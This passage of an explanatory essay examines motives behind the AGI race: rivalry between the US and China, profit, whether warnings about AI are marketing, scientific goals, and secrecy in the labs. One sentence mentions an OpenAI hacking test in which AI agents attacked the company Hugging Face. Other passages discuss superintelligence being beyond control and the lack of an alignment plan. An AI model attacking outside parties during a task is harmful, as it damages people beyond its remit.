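The same logic applies to governments. Aguirre says that countries publicly say they are pursuing AGI to lead in economics and science, but that some military leaders see it as potentially the biggest change in warfare since nuclear weapons. They fear that the first country to build it could gain a lead nobody else could close. Outsiders can't easily check what generals say in private, but former officials have made similar arguments in public. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) discusses a book by Henry Kissinger and two former technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. The three expected a "security dilemma of existential nature", meaning that each country's attempt to protect itself would make the others feel less safe.

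The Chinese and American governments were competing over AI before ChatGPT. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. But these policies concerned AI in general, which is useful to armies and economies even if AGI is never built.

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, thinks the chance of AGI appearing by 2030, or even 2041, is close to zero. He points out that defence contractors and the officials who buy weapons benefit from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory. AI companies also gain when they ask for safety rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. His account explains why some people might exaggerate the threat, but contractors would have the same interest if the threat were real.

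The American labs would probably keep racing without any fear of China, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers and researchers. That fear would matter more if the companies agreed to slow down, because their leaders and the American government could then object that China had made no such promise.

Aguirre responds that no human institution could control a superintelligence, so the country that built one first would not gain power from it. If both governments believed this, they would no longer prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. He also thinks they could check each other's compliance, because AI depends on specialised chips that only a handful of companies make. Governments could track those chips and limit the computing power used to train any model. But both governments would have to be convinced, because one that wrongly thought it could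 control AGI would still want to race.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Profit and rivalry explain recent years better than they explain the beginning of the race.

| Period | Source of money | New competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | Donors, early investors and Google | DeepMind, OpenAI |
| 2019–2022 | Microsoft and other large investors, plus some early sales | Microsoft, Anthropic |
| 2023–2026 | Investors and rapidly growing sales | xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba |

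Before 2019, AGI research brought in little revenue, and nobody could say when it would bring in more. Some investors may have hoped for an enormous return eventually, but they first had to believe that AGI was possible. Belief and curiosity therefore explain more of the research in this period. Aguirre thinks curiosity drove most AI research until about 2020. Google is a partial exception, because it could use DeepMind's machine learning in search and advertising whether or not AGI ever came.

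After ChatGPT's release, companies with no particular attachment to AGI joined the race. Meta and Alibaba are the clearest cases, because each already had a large business and took up AGI only once the technology was selling. This fits the commercial explanation well, but the timing doesn't establish that profit was the motive. ChatGPT showed that people would pay for AI, and it also threatened Google's business and made AGI look more feasible. A company that joined in 2024 could have been responding to any of these.

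### Whether warnings about AI are marketing

Companies can profit from talk of godlike or deadly AI, and some critics think profit is its main purpose. Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met in 1953 to plan their response to evidence that smoking was harmful. The cigarette makers avoided regulation by calling for more research, while AI companies, in his view, overwhelm the public with risks that might arise in future. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who calls the warnings "unsubstantiated claims of power" that distract people from damage to workers and the environment.

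Competitors make the accusation too. When Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was unusually good at breaking through computer security, Altman accused it of using fear to market the model, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman himself has warned that AGI could be catastrophic, so he presumably doesn't think every such warning is a sales pitch.

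The marketing hypothesis can mean that the warnings help companies or that the people who give the warnings don't believe them. The evidence for the first claim is reasonably good, since a machine that might take over the world also sounds capable of ordinary business tasks such as accounting. The second claim has been much harder to defend since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

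Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade ends, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

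That sacrifice makes him more credible, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. If frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, he could have profited from his warning. But he also accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and urged other researchers to consider speaking out, which suggests he wasn't trying to promote either company.

Current employees confirmed much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Nolan also quotes Marks as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Someone advertising AI would have good reason to call it powerful, but much less reason to tell customers and regulators that nobody knew how to control it.

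Other journalists criticised Coxon for being vague. Fortune (2026) quotes Taylor Lorenz, who wanted proof of specific negligence, and Ian Krietzberg, who pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company. These are fair objections to his claim that the companies are irresponsible, but weaker ones to his account of what his colleagues believe, because he had worked with them and several publicly agreed.

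The size of his audience adds nothing to the evidence. His post had more than 115 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, because Americans had turned against data centres between the two posts. Lichtenberg also notes that true and false warnings can spread in the same way, with people repeating what they have heard from others.

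People also feared AI before it had much commercial use. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Musk was already telling colleagues in 2016 that he dreaded DeepMind, in private messages that customers would not see.

Sceptics of superintelligence can accept that the fear is sincere. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks AI companies have no idea how to build superintelligence. But in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that conversations with people connected to OpenAI and Anthropic have increasingly convinced him that futurist ideas drive much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. His main example is an OpenAI hacking test in which AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, though he accepts that OpenAI may also have wanted a good result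 before its stock market listing. Newport has no stake in making AI look powerful, so his view is better evidence of the companies' sincerity than their own statements.

Anthropic's S-1 shows both sincere fear and commercial purpose. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risks fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Companies must disclose risks to investors, so the list alone doesn't show what Anthropic's leaders believe. But they also wrote a letter presenting the company as a way to gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, which makes fear of AI a reason to buy shares.

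Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's S-1 closely, thinks it plays down the danger of AI. He says it mentions extinction only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, which makes Anthropic sound like a normal company. If talk of doom were mainly a way to attract money, the company should have talked about it more when asking for $79 billion.

People can believe a warning and still profit from it. Someone who sells smoke alarms may fear fire and also have noticed that frightened people buy more alarms. Similarly, no one at an AI company has to lie, since its marketing department can choose which of the researchers' honest statements to publicise. Unlike the alarm seller, though, AI companies also make the thing they fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that this makes almost any warning from them sound suspicious, even though they see new models weeks before the public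 does and may know something the public doesn't.

The most useful evidence comes from decisions in which caution costs money. When Anthropic didn't release Mythos to the public, the podcaster Rob Wiblin called the decision costly and said the model could have pushed the company's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that he gave no basis for this estimate and that the model may not have been ready, in which case announcing it would have been free publicity before the share sale. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how much Anthropic could have earned.

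Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests how fear and profit can both lead a company to race. He said that its staff understand the danger but think no rival would be as responsible, so they believe they must reach superintelligence first. That belief may be sincere, but it is also convenient, because contracts and the share price give the company the same reason to race. Coxon told Axios that the company's fear of OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and could help justify pressing ahead.

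## Scientific goals as an explanation

Profit explains little about the early years of the race, when AGI research earned almost nothing. DeepMind's founders said they were doing science, which could mean pursuing any of three goals. A researcher can care deeply about one of them and little about the others.

### Understanding, building and discovery

Some researchers want to understand intelligence, including how brains produce it and what else could produce it. Others want to build an intelligent machine, as engineers once wanted to build an aeroplane. Others want a machine that will make discoveries in medicine, physics or mathematics, and would accept any other tool that did so. These goals lead to different decisions about a model that works well but that nobody can explain.

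| Goal | What counts as success | What to do with the unexplained model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A tested theory of how intelligence works | Study it, even if that delays the next one |
| Building | A machine that can do what people can | Make a more capable one |
| Discovery | New knowledge about something else | Give it open problems |

DeepMind's mission, to solve intelligence and then use that to solve everything else, combines three scientific goals. "Solve intelligence" could mean explaining it or reproducing it, and "solve everything else" is about using it to make discoveries.

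Researchers can pursue each goal alone. As a doctoral student at University College London, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis studied the mind without building a machine, helping to show that people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, also have trouble imagining new scenes.

Language models are the clearest case of building without understanding. Companies knew how to train them but had no theory that predicted what they would be able to do. An interviewee in Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis, had expected training on fourteen trillion words to give a pathetic result, and calls the models "unreasonably effective".

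AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that discovery doesn't require general intelligence. It can't hold a conversation or write a computer program. It also provides little understanding, since it predicts a protein's final shape but not how the protein folds into it.

AI researchers who see building as a route to understanding like to quote the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." But people can also create things they don't understand. Engineers, most of whom only wanted to pump water out of mines, built steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot began to work out the theory behind them in 1824. Their work did eventually help science, because it gave Carnot engines to think about.

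### What Hassabis wanted

The best evidence that science drove anyone in the race concerns Hassabis. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, spent more than thirty hours talking with him and also interviewed rivals and an estranged co-founder, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works. Mallaby concludes that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power". A biographer who depends on a subject's cooperation may be too generous, so Hassabis's choices are better evidence than Mallaby's conclusion.

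Before he was 18, Hassabis turned down a seven-figure offer to study at Cambridge, according to *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a page about his biography from the think tank CFR. He made a similar choice when he sold DeepMind in 2014. *Book review*, a detailed account of the biography on GreaterWrong, says Facebook offered more than Google did. Hassabis rejected Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

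Both decisions cost him money, so he probably wasn't mainly after wealth. The sale is weaker evidence that he wanted knowledge rather than power, because someone who hoped to control AGI would also have chosen the buyer with the most computers.

Mallaby himself finds a second ambition in Hassabis, who wants to surpass Newton and Einstein in understanding reality but also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science fiction novel who commands humanity's decisive battle against an alien species. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to build safe superintelligence together, with no competitors. That plan would have put a few people in charge of AGI, much as OpenAI's founders feared. Some of their fear had weaker grounds. Elon Musk called Hassabis an evil genius, citing Hassabis's past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

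Hassabis also speaks of science in religious terms. He told Mallaby that the true reason to build AI was "to draw closer to what might be called God", meaning whatever intelligence may have designed the universe. Kirkus Reviews quotes him as saying that understanding the universe's deep mystery "is my religion, kind of". These remarks make the scientific and religious explanations harder to separate, but they don't make his aim unscientific. Newton believed he was studying God's work, and that doesn't count against his physics. Hassabis also describes AI as a tool for studying the universe, which fits the goal of discovery better than a wish to understand intelligence for its own sake.

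DeepMind's founding argument was also about discovery. Barrington, in *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)*, summarises it as the claim that problems such as feeding a growing population and stabilising the financial system were becoming harder faster than people were getting better at solving them, and that more intelligence would close this "ingenuity gap".

Hassabis's curiosity probably helped to start the race, although he wanted a single project instead. Without him DeepMind would probably not have existed in 2010, and OpenAI's founders would have lacked the competitor they wrote about most. But a taste for science also held DeepMind back. According to *Book review*, Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, while Ilya Sutskever loved that OpenAI revered engineers. Around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve with size,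 and it fell behind for a while.

By 2023 Hassabis was talking like a competitor. Five months after ChatGPT's release, he told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on his lawn. His scientific goals may not have changed. But a lab that stops to understand its models can lose to one that goes straight on to building the next model, so competition favours people who keep building, whatever first attracted them to the field.

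### AlphaFold and the proofs of 2026

AlphaFold is the strongest evidence that a leading lab has used AI for science. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a single shape by experiment could take years. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could, and DeepMind later released free predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

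Epping, in *Intelligence You Can't Solve It With The Same Thing That Created It*, calls AlphaFold one of the century's genuine breakthroughs but objects to the aim to "solve everything else". Clever people industrialised the world and warmed the planet, he argues, so what humanity lacks is the wisdom to decide which problems to solve and for whom. This is a fair point about politics but much less so about proteins, because biologists lacked a method for finding their shapes.

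However, AlphaFold doesn't explain why anyone would want AGI, because a lab that cared only about discoveries could keep building specialised tools like it. The case for a general system is that it could work on problems that nobody knows how to design a tool for, perhaps because the solution needs a new idea.

Two mathematical results from late 2026 support that case. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one fixes the other. In some of these puzzles, nearly all the rules can hold at once, and in others hardly any can. The conjecture says that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for doing so would also solve a vast range of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

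The proof has consequences beyond puzzles. For many optimisation problems, researchers have fast methods that find a fairly good answer but not the best one, and the proof implies that beating the standard methods even slightly is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, mathematicians got an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

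These proofs show that AI can make major discoveries. Someone who joined a lab in 2015 hoping that its machines would one day advance science was right, at least about mathematics. Progress in medicine may be slower, because drugs have to be tested in patients, whereas a proof only has to be checked.

The proofs explain much less about intelligence. OpenAI released its proof in a form that Lean, a program for checking mathematics, can verify step by step. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows, but even someone who understood every line of the proof might not know how the model found the construction or whether it reasoned as a mathematician would.

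The proofs also do not show why OpenAI trained the model. A company preparing to sell shares to the public would be about as likely to publish them as a company devoted to knowledge, because they are an excellent advertisement for the model's intelligence.

### Objections to AGI as a scientific goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), sixteen researchers, some of them at Google and the AI company Hugging Face, argue that AGI is a bad goal for science. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

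- People use the same term for different things and think they agree.
- Vague concepts produce bad experiments. Some researchers claimed that a model showed "imagination" because it could link objects to a wider visual context, although nobody had shown that this resembles the human ability.
- Researchers present value judgements as technical facts. The paper's example is the "universal intelligence" that DeepMind's Shane Legg helped to define.
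- Luck and incentives select the goals. Researchers chase top scores on popular tests because high scores bring money and prestige, even when the tests are poor guides to real use.
- Builders who promise a general system can put off deciding what it is for, which makes it hard to test under normal working conditions.
- Most people have no say. Other disciplines, affected communities and researchers without huge computers can't help to choose the goals.

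The complaint about bad experiments is the most relevant to motives, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that AI researchers confuse science with engineering. A typical machine-learning paper presents a new method and shows that it scores higher than older ones. This may be useful engineering, but the researchers often test no hypothesis and don't say what result would have proved them wrong. If they then describe the higher score as a step towards AGI, readers may think they have learned something about intelligence.

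Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace AGI with many specific goals and let more kinds of people choose them. They concede that the AGI scale from Morris and colleagues avoids some of the traps, but doubt that a better definition would solve the problem. People like AGI as a goal because it unites the field behind one vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage exaggeration however carefully anyone defines them.

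This is a good argument about how to organise research, but people can sincerely pursue a poorly chosen goal. Biologists have studied life for centuries without agreeing on a definition. Researchers can do excellent work on specific problems, such as protein shapes, while hoping for something vaguer in the long run. The criticism most weakens the claim that the labs are trying to understand intelligence, since higher scores are a way to measure progress in building it rather than understanding it.

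Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, treats AGI as an illusion that distracts governments. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which he called AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". If he is right, nobody can have a scientific theory of AGI or discover that a machine has reached it, and each company in the race can choose its own definition of success.

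An empty concept could still attract scientists, just as the hope of making gold attracted capable chemists to alchemy. The emptiness also doesn't favour any other explanation, since investors and generals would be pursuing the same illusion. Mueller's argument is weaker against the goal of discovery, because mathematicians can recognise a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without deciding whether the system that produced it is generally intelligent.

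### What influential papers valued

Some evidence about the field's aims comes from what researchers wrote for one another before ChatGPT. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, took the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each one and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities that the writers presented as good. They found 59 such values in all. These were the most common:

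| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation to new data or tasks | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Benefits to society were far less prominent. Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no social need, 17 mentioned one without explaining how the work related to it, 11 explained the connection somewhat and only 4 did so rigorously. Two of the 100 mentioned that the work could do harm. Even efficiency usually meant being able to build something larger, and only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued using few resources.

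The list looks more like the values of people building systems than of people trying to explain the mind. Performance, the most common value, usually meant a higher score than earlier systems. But Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers, and methods that other researchers can use tend to be cited often. They also point out that researchers write conference papers to persuade reviewers. The study is therefore better evidence of what the field rewarded than of what researchers privately wanted.

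After correcting for chance, two researchers labelling the same paper agreed only moderately on its values, but the team agreed well on which values were most common overall. The ranking therefore deserves more weight than the exact percentages.

Over the same decade, the share of the papers with at least one author at a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. The share with an author at a large technology firm, such as Google or Microsoft, rose from 13% to 47%. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites research suggesting that AI work narrowed to fewer tasks and methods as companies gained influence. If so, money affected which scientific questions researchers could pursue, even when curiosity motivated them.

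### What researchers say they want

The largest survey of AI researchers is UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), which covers the views of 4,260 people in summer 2024. The team asked about the risks and benefits of AI, who should be responsible for it, how companies should obtain training data and whether AGI is inevitable. A published analysis of the survey describes no question about why respondents work on AI, so their motives must be inferred from indirect evidence.

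That analysis, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), reports that 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The question didn't define AGI or mention a date. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Their belief may have made them impatient, or they may have accepted it more readily because they were already enthusiastic about AI.

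Tech Brew (2025) reports that 75% of respondents expected AI to improve access to education, 72% expected it to make jobs easier and 57% expected it to improve access to healthcare. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked about government funding, healthcare and education were much more popular than military AI. These answers are consistent with wanting AI to be useful, but people can expect a benefit without having chosen their career for it.

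Respondents also saw a gap between their own priorities and those of companies. Most agreed that the technology industry has too much influence over the direction of AI research, and most wanted advanced models to be open source. One wrote that their main worry was that universities no longer lead research.

The AAAI survey comes closer to measuring researchers' aims. In it, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. Most researchers in that sample didn't treat AGI as their first priority, but the question didn't let them choose between understanding, building and discovery as aims.

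The UCL sample has weaknesses as a guide to the race. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% finished it, and the team used answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* criticises the team for not reporting any effort to reduce or measure bias from some kinds of people being less likely to reply. AI Impacts runs a competing survey, for which it reports a response rate of 15%, but the criticism is reasonable.

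Most of the UCL respondents (77%) worked at universities or research organisations. The people who train the largest models are a small group inside a few companies, and they may differ from academics who chose not to join them. O'Donovan and colleagues found some differences between sectors. For example, researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

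A remark by Geoffrey Hinton shows how a researcher's motive can differ from an employer's. Hinton worked part-time at Google for a decade while teaching in Toronto. According to *Book review*, he once told Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton gave an answer that is believable because it doesn't flatter him. He said he could make the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

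Google had other reasons to employ people like Hinton, since better neural networks improved its search engine, translation and advertising. Curiosity like his helps a company by making talented people work hard, as other motives do. It would affect the company's direction only if enough key researchers threatened to leave over the choice of projects. If every researcher at a frontier lab lost interest in science but stayed for the salary, progress might slow, since bored people have fewer ideas. Customers and rivals would probably still keep the race going.

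### Secrecy and the cost of large experiments

A lab that wanted to add to public knowledge would probably publish its methods, but the frontier labs now publish much less about theirs than they used to. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. The developers of several of the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose the training code, model size, amount of data or length of training.

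According to two more Stanford figures cited in the newsletter Analytics Drift, developers released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without training code, and the average score on an index of companies' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in a year. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) had already reported that the industry was withholding key information.

The share of AI conference papers that companies write or fund has also fallen. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that, at five AI conferences, the share of experimental papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. The papers that companies still publish document their methods better than before, possibly because the people writing them are doing essentially academic research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025)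 finds that industry funded 0.6% of papers at leading conferences in 1998 and 9% in 2022, but that the share had been falling since 2020. Part of both declines could come from universities publishing more rather than companies publishing less.

Many newer companies have published hardly any research. A July 2026 analysis of AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion found that over half had never led a scientific paper, according to a *Science* report quoted by (Roughly) Daily. The start-ups together produced one in every thousand AI papers in 2025. John Ioannidis, one of the researchers, called this "a very weird paradox" for a field that is supposedly reshaping science. However, most of these start-ups sell products and never claimed to be research labs, and the analysis leaves out Google DeepMind because Google is a public company.

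It also left out other ways of sharing research. In the same report, again quoted by (Roughly) Daily, a critic named Ghosh says companies should be judged by whether they release enough code, data or model weights for others to check their work and build on it. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds. By this test, the leading Chinese companies do better than the American ones, since many of the Chinese companies release their weights. They also publish more papers. That could reflect a stronger commitment to science, but giving models away can also help a company that is behind win users from the leader.

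Secrecy counts most heavily against the claim that labs want to add to the public understanding of intelligence. It counts less against the claim that they want to make discoveries, because a lab can hide how it trained a model and still publish what the model found, as OpenAI did with its proof. But commercial interests can interfere with sharing discovery tools too, as AlphaFold shows. DeepMind released the code for the version that led to the Nobel Prize, but in 2024 it described a successor, AlphaFold 3, without releasing the code. Google's parent company owns a drug-discovery business that uses the technology. Scientists protested, and DeepMind released the code six months later for non-commercial use.

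Defenders of the labs reply that some experiments are expensive. Physicists needed the Large Hadron Collider, which cost roughly $5 billion to build, to find the Higgs boson, and nobody concludes that they were motivated by profit. AI researchers who want to know what a much larger model can do need a much larger computer. OpenAI tried to fund its research with donations but couldn't raise enough, and Hassabis sold DeepMind partly because he disliked spending time on fundraising.

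This is a good answer to the charge that taking commercial money proves a commercial aim. It is a weaker defence of secrecy. Governments paid for the collider, and the founding convention of CERN, which runs it, requires the laboratory to make its results public, so physicists got their machine without having to hide how it worked. AI labs are secretive largely because they took money from investors who expect a return. Some of the secrecy may also come from a real fear of misuse, the reason Sutskever gave in 2016 for sharing less as AGI came closer.

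The scale of the spending also weakens the comparison with physics. The five companies with the largest budgets planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, enough for about 165 colliders. Much of that money pays for computers that answer customers' questions rather than for experiments. Scientists may be glad to use the same computers, but that doesn't explain why companies buy them, just as astronomers' curiosity doesn't explain why governments developed the missiles that astronomers later used as rockets.
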